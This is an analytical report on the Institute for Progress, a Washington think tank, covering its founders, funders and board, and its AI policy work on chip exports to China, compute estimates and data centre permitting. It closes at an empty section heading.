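# The Institute for Progress and its work on US AI policy

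## What is the Institute for Progress, who funds it, and how does it try to change policy?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on US policy towards science, technology and industry. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp set it up in 2021 and launched it in January 2022 with programmes on skilled immigration, pandemic preparedness and government funding for science. It later added an AI team, which by 2026 had become a regular source of numbers and proposals in Washington's disputes over AI chip exports, data centres and the testing of powerful models. IFP spent a modest $3.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data, which compiles the tax returns of American non-profits.

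### Founders and programmes

Watney and Stapp both held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and both later directed policy work at the Progressive Policy Institute, which sits near the centre of the Democratic Party. In between, Watney worked at the R Street Institute, according to the Institute for Progress' *Caleb Watney*, and Stapp worked at the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), according to ICLE's *Alec Stapp*. Their experience on both sides of the political centre was useful preparation for promoting the Institute for Progress' ideas to both parties.

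In *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), the Institute for Progress' launch essay, Watney and Stapp blame American government for stagnation. Productivity growth has declined since the 1970s, and a subway extension in New York can cost up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one abroad. They argue that over fifty years the country added veto points at nearly every level, neglected state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) and let polarisation raise the stakes of every debate. They infer that policy changes can reverse the slowdown. Officials can remove rules that block new technology, pay for research directly, or promise in advance to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, as the US did with COVID vaccines.

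This diagnosis is hasty. The essay gives no estimate of how much of the slowdown came from veto points, and productivity also slowed in rich countries with quite different institutions. The essay's second argument matters more for AI. The founders wrote that technology is path-dependent, meaning that where and when people first develop it shapes what it becomes. They wanted the technological frontier to stay in a country that is big, open to immigrants and a liberal democracy, and they thought only the United States was all three. IFP's AI proposals rest on the same premise.

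IFP now has five programmes: metascience (the study of how governments and others fund and organise science, and how they could do it better), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Tim Fist directs the emerging technology programme. According to the Institute for Progress' *Tim Fist*, he was a machine-learning engineer at a software company and head of strategy at an AI hardware firm before joining the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. An undated staff list from the Institute for Progress also includes Saif Khan, Tim Hwang, Tao Burga and Jonah Weinbaum among the technology fellows, and the independent researcher Miles Brundage as a non-resident senior fellow, though some may have left since.

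Much of this team's work concerns compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to AI. Developers need compute for training, which makes a model by processing data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory, so a chip can be poor at training but good at inference. The Institute for Progress (2025) estimates that the H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet US export controls, is 20% faster at inference than the generally stronger H100. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence to sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Since October 2022 the US has used them to restrict sales of AI chips to China, and IFP opposes selling China the advanced ones.

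IFP treats immigration policy as partly AI policy. In March 2025 it told the White House that most PhD-level AI researchers in the US are foreign-born and that immigrants founded 66% of the top AI start-ups. In 2022 its founders had bet that the executive branch could admit more such people without waiting for Congress, for instance through the O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability". They preferred it to the H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that ties the holder to one employer. In 2026 the executive branch moved the other way. The immigration service proposed a fee of about $103,000 on H-1B visas, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed one of $100,000 on STEM OPT, which lets foreign science graduates of American universities stay on to work. IFP published a guide to the H-1B fee in September and an attack on the STEM OPT fee in October, calling student work "America's most important pipeline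 for global talent". Its earlier figures partly support this, since 72% of immigrant founders of AI start-ups first arrived on student visas, though they may not all have used OPT.

The metascience programme started from complaints familiar to working scientists. Lead researchers report spending 44% of their time on grant paperwork, and their average age at the National Institutes of Health rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. IFP wants funding agencies to run experiments on their own practices. In February 2022 it published a plan for the National Science Foundation to award some grants by lottery, and in July 2026 it argued that each science agency should have its own metascience unit. The programme now includes work on AI, such as another July 2026 piece advising the Department of Energy on which problems to choose for the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to apply AI to research.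 Three publications are linked to the programme. Statecraft, which IFP launched with the Policy Entrepreneurs Network, publishes interviews with officials about how they got something done, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*. Macroscience is Tim Hwang's newsletter on science policy. New Things Under the Sun is an ongoing review of academic research on innovation by the economist Matt Clancy, who used to work at IFP and now works for its largest known funder.

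### Money and governance

That funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its first grant to IFP was $2,215,000 over a year and a half, made in October 2021, three months before the launch, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*. In 2023 it recommended three more grants, worth $9,341,660 over three years, or about $3.1 million a year. That could have covered all of IFP's spending in 2023, which was also about $3.1 million, according to tax data in Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress*.

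The other early donors gave less, where amounts are known. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists $480,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. It also lists FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen recommended the new institute to his blog's readers in Marginal Revolution's *Institute for Progress*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $248,730 to connect federal agencies with researchers who study science. Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation also support the institute. More recently, the climate funder Giving Green planned a grant of unstated size for work on permits and power lines, according to its *Institute for Progress* (2025).

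IFP takes no money from corporations or foreign governments, which matters because it makes recommendations about Nvidia's sales. It describes the vast majority of its funding as unrestricted, meaning not tied to a project. Watney favours this kind of funding on principle, and he criticised project-based funding in an April 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China. IFP's income fell from $8.2 million in 2023 to $1.1 million in 2024, probably because it booked multi-year grants in the year that donors promised them. A sister organisation at the same address, IFP Action, handles political advocacy. It received $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, according to Cause IQ, and spent only $181,000 in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *IFP Action*.

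In July 2026, Caleb Watney left IFP to join its main funder, Coefficient Giving. According to the funder's announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he oversees its US AI policy work, its government relations and its Abundance and Growth Fund, which Clancy directs. Watney kept a seat on IFP's board, so he helps govern a grantee while overseeing the two budgets it would most naturally apply to. Neither the announcement nor his IFP biography includes anything about him stepping aside when IFP's grants come up.

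IFP's stated rule covers companies and foreign governments, and the known grants are consistent with it. It would be much harder for IFP to claim independence from Coefficient Giving. The funding does not show that Coefficient dictates IFP's conclusions, because unrestricted money gives a donor little control over any single paper, and a donor worried about AI will tend to choose groups that already share the worry. But when IFP and other groups that Coefficient funds agree on a disputed question, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders.

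The rest of the outside board also has close ties to IFP. Dan Correa comes from the Federation of American Scientists, to which IFP gave $180,041 for research. Zachary Graves is from the Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network. IFP ran a fellowship with both organisations in 2022 and called them "our friends" in *Introducing the Endless Frontier Fellowship* (2022). Tamara Winter works at Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the Collisons' company. Small think tanks often have boards like this, which seldom ask hard questions.

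### Policy entrepreneurship

IFP calls its method policy entrepreneurship, and it begins with choosing an issue. The founders took a three-part test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Under this test, a problem should be important, neglected by others, and tractable, which in Washington means politically possible. The founders also argued that the issues with the most media coverage are often the least likely to lead to legislation, because publicity turns them into partisan fights. So IFP looks for changes that neither party has yet made its own. The founders reasoned that even a small chance of altering a trillion-dollar bill is worth a good deal of effort.

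Stapp explains how to get proposals through Congress in *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024). A party can pass most laws alone only if it holds the presidency, the House and sixty Senate seats, which had happened for only seven months since 1981, in 2009 and 2010. He advises cutting a proposal down until it fits inside a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence act. His example is permitting reform, the effort to speed up official approval of construction. Senator Joe Manchin failed to get a full package through, but a few of its smaller pieces became law in the debt-ceiling deal of June 2023.

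Officials must also be able to carry out a law. Stapp uses an example from the writer Jennifer Pahlka. In 2014 California voters downgraded thefts of property worth under $950 and let people with old convictions benefit. Criminal records do not include the value of what was stolen, so software could not find the eligible cases and people had to search paper files. A later measure on marijuana convictions depended on information that was in the records, and software identified 144,000 of those convictions. IFP therefore names agencies, statutes and existing powers throughout its proposals, and Watney thinks whoever writes a brief should also promote it in Congress.

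IFP measures its success by "counterfactual" impact, meaning change that would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so claims of such impact are easiest to believe on issues where few others were pushing for change. They are harder to believe for AI policy in 2025, when a great many others were.

### Twelve recommendations and the AI Action Plan

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. IFP sent twelve recommendations on 15 March. The administration published the plan on 23 July, and the policy database AGORA includes the text under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares IFP's recommendations with the plan. CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute when IFP sent its recommendations.

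| IFP's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Special compute zones: fast permits and power for giant data centres, in return for strict security | Exemptions from environmental review and federal land for data centres; no zones, no such bargain | Partly |
| Prizes for American open-source models | Support for open models, but no prizes | No |
| Free hosting of such models on the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing | Wider access to the Resource; no free hosting | Partly |
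| A large programme on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs | A programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the defence research agency | Yes |
| Research on tamper-resistant chips and servers | Nothing comparable | No |
| AI-assisted mathematical proof that critical software has no bugs | Nothing comparable | No |
| A pilot data centre that can withstand top state hackers | Standards for high-security data centres; no pilot | Partly |
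| A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute | CAISI to test American and foreign models for national security risks | Yes |
| Easier visas and green cards for AI talent | Nothing | No |
| Looser export limits for chips with anti-smuggling features | A study of location checks on chips; no looser limits | Partly |
| Export controls on inference chips such as the H20 | Nothing | No |
| More money and powers for BIS | More monitoring of chips abroad; no money | No |

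The plan includes two of the twelve recommendations in full, four in part and none of the other six. These matches are weak evidence of influence, because so many people asked for the same things. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments that April, and within days IFP had used AI to sort them. The Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, 93% of them from individuals, who mostly wrote a few hostile lines about AI and copyright. From the substantive submissions, most of them from organisations, IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations, including 1,129 on infrastructure, 721 on security, 605 on evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. Common requests included federal land for data centres, exemptions from environmental review, interpretability research, a stronger AI Safety Institute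 and location features on chips, and nearly everything IFP got from the plan was among them.

Popularity does not explain the plan either. A bigger BIS budget, controls on the H20 and visa reform for AI talent were also common requests, and the administration took up none of them. It seems to have chosen among the many requests according to its own preferences. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made its own comparison and likewise separated the actions that matched trends in the comments from those that came from the administration's "own internal guideposts". IFP's counts are totals by topic, so they do not show how many organisations wanted, for example, controls on the H20, and the comments include IFP's own submission.

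Better evidence of influence would be an official's account of the drafting, or an unusual idea that appeared in the plan intact. The plan includes neither of IFP's most distinctive proposals, which were to offer fast permits in exchange for strict security and to lower the cap on small shipments, through which shell companies could each order up to 1,700 advanced chips. The lack of credit to IFP isn't evidence either way, because IFP had agreed that the government could reuse its text without attribution. The plan shows that IFP and the administration agreed about a fair amount, but it is weak evidence that IFP changed the administration's mind.

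## Why does it oppose selling advanced AI chips to China, and do its numbers hold up?

IFP thinks that selling advanced chips to China would give away America's largest advantage in AI. It argues that more compute lets a country train better models, run more experiments and serve more users, and that American sales largely determine how much compute China has because China makes few advanced chips of its own.

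The evidence that China makes few advanced chips is strong, at least for 2025 and 2026. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates 2026 production, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's then-flagship B300 chip, at 6.89 million for the US and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Outside analysts think that only 5–20% of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, compared with a likely 60–80% of Nvidia's newest. China also makes very little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. IFP expected China to make enough of it in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, equivalent to about 55,000 B300s. Every Huawei AI chip that outsiders are known to have taken apart contained a processor from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei may have been using up stock from before the US tightened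 its rules.

Feith (2026), a former State Department official, gave the Senate Banking Committee the same production estimates in June 2026. His testimony is a sign of how widely IFP's numbers are used, but it isn't independent support for them.

### The H20, the B30A and the H200

IFP first made this case in April 2025, when Washington was worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had come close to the best American ones. Fist (2025) presented it to a House science subcommittee on 8 April in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, and IFP published *The H20 Problem* a week later. IFP argued that DeepSeek's success didn't prove that export controls fail, because DeepSeek had trained its models largely on Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips. The US had been slow to restrict those chips, so Nvidia could sell them to China legally.

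At that point Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock of them. US rules already banned the export of such chips for use in a supercomputer above a certain size. IFP calculated that the buyers would have to spread the order over about 500 data centres to stay within the limit, which would make little sense for an AI company. It also argued that Tencent, one of the buyers, had probably broken the rule already when it trained a large model. This evidence is weaker because, by IFP's own calculation, Tencent would have needed at least four months to train the model on a legal cluster, which is how long IFP thinks DeepSeek took to train a model of similar size.

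Shortly after IFP published, Nvidia disclosed that the government had stopped H20 sales to China over the same concern about supercomputers. IFP probably published too late to have caused that decision. Later in 2025 the administration approved sales of a limited number of H20s, and then Chinese regulators banned Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The next dispute was over the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. Buyers could largely make up for the lower performance by installing twice as many chips, and IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one of B300s. It expected the US to get 31 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if B30As were sold to China.

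American buyers get about 75% of the 6.89 million, or 5.17 million. That is 31 times the 167,000 that IFP expects China to make, which is roughly the midpoint of the Huawei range plus another 50% for other Chinese designers. If China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to make, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, it would gain about 1.1 million more, and the ratio would drop to 4. In IFP's most aggressive scenario, where other American chip companies sell to China too, China would come out slightly ahead. President Trump ruled out sales of the most advanced chips in a television interview in November 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025).

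A month later Trump allowed sales of the H200, which uses the older Hopper design. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) had warned against this shortly before the announcement. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. CNAS (2026), Fist's former think tank, noted that the rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number customers have bought for use in the US. Only the H200 and a rival chip from AMD fall under both this rule and a new 25% tariff.

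### How the H200 estimate works

IFP estimated that the US would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage over China in compute produced in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled, and a 1.2- to 6.7-fold advantage if H200 sales were unrestricted. The ranges are wide mainly because the estimates depend on the number format used to measure compute and on Chinese demand.

IFP's estimate of a 49-fold American advantage in computing power depends on how many bits chips use to store each number. The FP8 format uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, so FP4 is faster but less accurate. A B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while H200s and Huawei's chips can't calculate in FP4 at all. If American companies use only FP8, their advantage is 21-fold. IFP assumes that about 70% of American compute could benefit from FP4. Tripling the speed of that 70% multiplies the American total by 2.4, which raises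 the advantage to about 50-fold, close to IFP's figure. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that no company was yet getting FP4's extra speed in training, so 21 was the better estimate for training at that time.

The figure of 31 in the B30A report is consistent with this. BIS's measure of performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives a B300 a score 1.5 times as high in FP4 as in FP8. Dividing 31 by 1.5 gives 21.

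Once sales begin, Chinese demand affects the figures most. IFP assumes that China would spend about as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% of the compute for its money, because H200s are worse value for training. With FP8, unrestricted sales leave the US 4.0 times ahead if Chinese demand is low and 1.3 times ahead if it is high. With FP4, the figures are 6.7 and 2.1. (The same report's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure, and IFP doesn't explain the small difference.) Doubling the estimate of Huawei's output would halve the starting figure of 21, but it would have much less effect after large sales, when most of China's new chips would be American.

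IFP also addresses Nvidia's marketing claim that Blackwell chips have 30 times the H200's inference performance. If that were typical, H200 sales would hardly matter. IFP divides the 30 by 2 because companies weren't yet using FP4 at scale, by 3.5 because engineers could connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia assumed, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. This leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The 3.5 is doubtful because it depends on a networking feature that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. IFP's industry contacts estimate that without this feature, Blackwell's advantage is 2.5–5 times for typical large models, still far below 30.

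The unrestricted scenarios are not what happened, though. A million H200s is about the most that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) thinks the January rule would permit. An H200 is about 40% as fast as a B300 in FP8, so a million of them equal roughly 400,000 B300s. On the same basis China's own expected output is about 250,000, and American buyers get about 5.2 million. The advantage would therefore fall from 21 to about 8. This is a real loss, but a much smaller one than the headline range suggests. (IFP's March report seems to use a lower estimate of Chinese output, which would make the result nearer 10.)

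### When sales to China take chips from American buyers

This leaves open whether Nvidia would make extra chips for China or take them from American customers. Suppose the US gets 21 units of compute and China makes 1. If Nvidia produces 6 extra units and sells them to China, the US has 21 units to China's 7, a ratio of 3. If those 6 units come out of the American share instead, the US has 15 to China's 7, a ratio of about 2.1.

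The January rule requires exporters to certify that their sales won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. BIS gave no method for checking this, and in March 2026 IFP proposed one that treats chips already in stock separately from newly made chips.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling chips already in stock to China would deprive Americans of them. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its sales of Hopper chips had fallen from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, the hourly price of renting an H200 rose during 2025, which is some evidence that Americans would be deprived. Some American companies might buy H200s at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese customers, and IFP suggests that BIS ask for private order and price data to find out.

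IFP found strong evidence that making new H200s displaces production of better chips. The two compete for TSMC factory time, memory and packaging, and suppliers had sold out of all three for much of 2026. An H200 needs six stacks of memory and a Blackwell B200 needs eight, so 100,000 H200s use the memory of 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is more than twice as fast, so the US loses about 1.7 units of compute for each unit China gains. In the illustration, if China gained 6 new units, American buyers would lose about 10. The US would then have 10.8 units to China's 7, a ratio of 1.5.

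This is a maximum, since it assumes that memory makers can't expand production at all. Chips already in stock could also fill much of what the rule permits, so displacement is a weaker objection to the current policy than to unlimited sales. Still, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. It then stopped while waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers. Later that month, it announced that it would resume H200 production.

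### From compute to months

In August 2026, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* put the American advantage over China at 50–100 times in chip production but only about 10 times in usable compute, because Chinese companies also have older American chips, smuggled ones and rented capacity abroad. IFP estimated that American models were about eight months ahead, and that the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. Part of that gain would come from stopping adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model without permission. IFP wants a longer lead partly to give the US more time to deal with the risks of advanced AI.

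Outside estimates of the current US lead are close to IFP's. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the US is six to nine months ahead and has about seven times China's compute.

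| Source | What it counts | US compute advantage |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | AI supercomputers already in use | about 5 |
| IFP, October 2025 | Chips produced in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 |
| IFP, December 2025 | The same, in FP8 or FP4 | 21 or 49 |
| IFP, December 2025 | The same, with unrestricted H200 sales | 6.7 to 1.2 |
| IFP, August 2026 | Chips produced | 50–100 |
| IFP, August 2026 | Compute that each side can use | about 10 |
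| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Compute capacity | about 7 |

Stanford University's annual AI Index seems to contradict these leads, putting the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported the figure under the title *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. But it compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (The Next Web, 2026). A percentage difference between such scores means little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point gap is usually interpreted to mean that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The models may also differ greatly on hard tasks even if people rate their answers to everyday questions similarly.

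IFP's case is weakest where it converts an advantage in compute into a lead in months. IFP says that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If only compute mattered, a country with a tenth as much of it would be about 17 months behind (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 5, in years). The actual lag seems to be about half that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as copying published methods, using their chips more efficiently and distilling American models. Compute probably still matters a lot, but a given change in the chip ratio may change the lag by much less than this formula implies. Distillation is a particular problem for IFP's argument, because a developer who learns from a rival's outputs can stay fairly close behind with much less compute.

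On 19 October 2026 the Institute for Progress published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which claims that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 using powers it already has. This is very ambitious. If the lead is now eight months, doubling it would mean that the best Chinese models of December 2027 would be only as good as the best American models of August 2026. Chinese developers would have to make only about six months' progress in fourteen months. Chip controls work slowly because China keeps the chips it has, so most of the change would probably have to come from stopping distillation and cutting off access to chips abroad.

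### Chipmaking equipment

IFP's production estimates all assume that China can't buy the machines it needs to make advanced chips in quantity. IFP says its forecast that China will make only 1–2% as much as the US in 2026 holds if America and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on equipment. It therefore treats bans on chip sales as the best way to keep the US advantage in the short term, and limits on equipment as the best way in the long term.

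Its main request is to bar all exports to China of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. American law alone can't easily achieve this, because the leading maker, ASML, is Dutch, and Japan makes important tools too. If only American firms stopped selling, China could buy from their competitors. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* supports a similar policy and criticizes the current rules for depending partly on what buyers declare they will do with a machine. It recommends judging machines by what they can produce and restricting ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese factories.

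Critics reply that equipment controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. An article in American Affairs argued that Chinese factories would have been reluctant to use inferior domestic tools if the US had left them a choice, and that the October 2022 controls gave Chinese toolmakers the chance to win their business. This is probably true, and it makes the long-run benefit of equipment controls uncertain. But Chinese toolmakers would have to catch up on some of the hardest machines in the world to build, and IFP would value a delay of several years because it expects AI to advance very quickly in that time.

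Two bills in Congress would write parts of this programme into law. The MATCH Act would press allies to match America's equipment controls, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in sales of advanced chips to China. Neither appears to have become law. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* groups them with bills on chip security and remote access as attempts to preserve the American advantage. In August 2026 IFP was still asking Congress and BIS to strengthen equipment controls and close gaps in chip controls.

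### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and other supporters of exports argue that American chips would take the market that Huawei needs in order to grow. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that cutting China off will push it to develop its own chips more effectively. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank and one of IFP's main opponents, agrees. But like IFP, it wants to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment that America coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands.

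IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to guarantee Huawei customers whatever the US does. Chinese policy has largely matched this expectation. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, while considering H200s for advanced research. It is hard to keep China dependent on American chips when its government limits purchases in this way. IFP's reply is weaker on software. IFP concedes that a complete ban could lead Beijing to direct Huawei's chips to expert developers like DeepSeek, who would improve the software that runs on them. It thinks this is happening anyway, and that better software would be of little use without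 more chips.

Others think modest sales would do little harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the main question is whether the US sells China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million, and it cites IFP's estimate that, without restrictions, China would buy more than 2 million in a year. IFP's own arithmetic fits this view fairly well, since the January cap would leave the US about 8 times ahead in new compute, though much depends on whether the cap holds.

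Washington could also peg exports to China's own production, selling only chips no better than Huawei's and only as many as Huawei makes. In the illustration above, China would go from 1 unit to 2 and the American advantage would halve to 10.5. The peg would rule out the H200, which has 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip of 2025. It would also let China buy more American chips each time Huawei raised its output, which would reward the growth the US wants to slow.

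Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It argues that developers adapt their methods and that the grey market grows faster than enforcement. It recommends combining export controls with other measures, such as limits on access to finished models. IFP's proposals on distillation suggest that the institute partly agrees.

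The public argument has often been cruder than this. Leicht defends selling the H20 in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, but complains that other supporters of exports had started calling their opponents "doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The label is irrelevant here, because someone who expects no catastrophe could still want the US to have more compute than China.

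## How would it build data centres at home and keep control of chips sent abroad?

Chips are useful only if their owners can power them, so America's advantage in compute also depends on how quickly it builds data centres. The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) introduced a three-part series on this problem that ran from June 2024 to February 2025. IFP wants the largest training clusters to be in the US because American agencies can more easily oversee them there and protect the finished models from theft.

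### Why large data centres take so long

The second part, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, starts from the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Developers could put off building bigger clusters by using their chips more efficiently or training for longer. Perfect efficiency would shrink the cluster they need by a factor of 2.5. Longer training would shrink it by at most another factor of 4.4, because beyond about 14 months a developer would do better to wait for newer chips. Together these savings come to a factor of 11, which fivefold yearly growth would use up in 18 months. The Institute for Progress therefore expected the largest clusters to grow from about 100,000 chips in 2024 to about a million in 2030. A million-chip cluster would draw around 5 gigawatts (GW), the output of several large nuclear plants.

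IFP estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. The numbers behind this are shaky. IFP puts the growth in demand at 60% to 330% of the growth in American supply, but 130 GW is more than 400% of 30 GW. Its forecast of 40 million chips shipped in 2030 is too low, because shipments that start at 4.8 million in 2023 and grow by 50% a year would reach about 82 million.

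American supply should also be compared with American demand rather than world demand, but the worry remains even then. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a report from the Washington security think tank CSIS, includes a high-growth scenario in which data centres in the US alone add over 80 GW of new demand by 2030. Money is not the obstacle, since Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026.

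The delays have several causes. When IFP wrote, proposed power plants totalling 1,570 GW were waiting to connect to the grid, more than the capacity of all existing American plants, and developers typically withdraw over 70% of such projects. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and one line from Kansas to Indiana needed the consent of 1,700 landowners. Transformers took one to two years to arrive. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that the wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, had reached seven years.

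Companies can avoid the grid by generating power on site, which IFP thought was the fastest way to reach 5 GW. But the leading maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and small reactors and advanced geothermal plants were still unproven at scale.

Another obstacle is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. Opponents can sue over the quality of the study. In a talk called *Compute in America*, which shares its title with the series he co-wrote, Arnab Datta called this risk of litigation the main barrier, ahead of any shortage of energy. His claim is hard to reconcile with the turbine backlog, which litigation did not cause.

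### Special compute zones

In the last part, *A Policy Playbook* (February 2025), the Institute for Progress proposed special compute zones where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. A White House "czar" would first have agencies list suitable sites, such as federal land, existing nuclear plants, coal plants about to close and places with good geothermal resources. Remote sites suit training clusters because they don't need to be near customers, unlike data centres that answer users' requests.

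Next, agencies would speed up permits by making more use of categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of activity from full NEPA review and cut the wait from months or years to weeks. IFP also wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence. He could use it to make suppliers fill data centres' orders for turbines and transformers before other orders. IFP thought the Act's lending powers might also let officials waive environmental review and override state and local zoning. Earlier projects under the Act had all gone through review, so waiving it would have been a big change.

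The government would also share the risk of new kinds of power plant. A company building a small reactor may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before the Department of Energy can pay out any loan money. IFP wants the department to release the money in stages, starting with work that doesn't affect the environment, such as design.

In return, companies would have to protect their data centres against the best state hackers. They would meet the standards for defence contractors that handle sensitive information, screen staff, and let government teams try to break in. IFP thinks companies underinvest in security because each fears falling behind its rivals. It expects them to accept the cost in exchange for speed, because they will pay a lot to avoid leaving hardware idle. A data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $11,250 a year per chip over four years,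 while the electricity cost about $550.

Building on federal land limits local control, but it also triggers the federal review that IFP wants to avoid. A company that builds on private land without federal money may not need NEPA review at all, so it has less to gain from a zone.

### What the government did

President Biden signed an order on data centre sites in January 2025, about three weeks before IFP published its zones proposal. He opened federal land to large AI data centres, attached some security requirements, and told developers to match their electricity demand with new clean power. The order resembles IFP's plan, which came too late to have inspired it, but IFP's October report had raised the same problems and may have had some influence. IFP complained that the order did too little about permits and security, and that it ruled out the gas plants that companies would need in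 the short term.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 and issued his own. He told agencies to find categorical exclusions and offer federal land, and he dropped the clean power rule. He also told the Commerce Department to give qualifying projects financial support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants Congress to oversee that support. The Institute for Progress had asked for much of what Trump ordered in its March submission, and the AI developer Anthropic also urged the executive branch to use its existing powers to speed up construction.

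Like the Action Plan, Trump's order offered fast permits without requiring strict security in return. This weakens IFP's whole scheme, because the government can't use fast permits as an incentive for strict security if developers can get them without it.

IFP had earlier argued for exempting subsidised chip factories from environmental review. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered factories federal money, and those that took it became subject to NEPA review. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of these projects, including those that started construction by the end of that year. This matched what IFP wanted, but chipmakers and senators from both parties had wanted it too.

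The clearest documented involvement of the Institute for Progress (IFP) is with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. IFP's *Emerging Technology* page lists comments, dated 4 March 2026, on FERC's proposed rules for "large loads" such as AI data centres. In June FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads that can reduce their demand when power is short. FERC would probably have acted without IFP's comments, because in October 2025 the energy secretary had told it to take up the subject.

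### Local opposition and the revised plan

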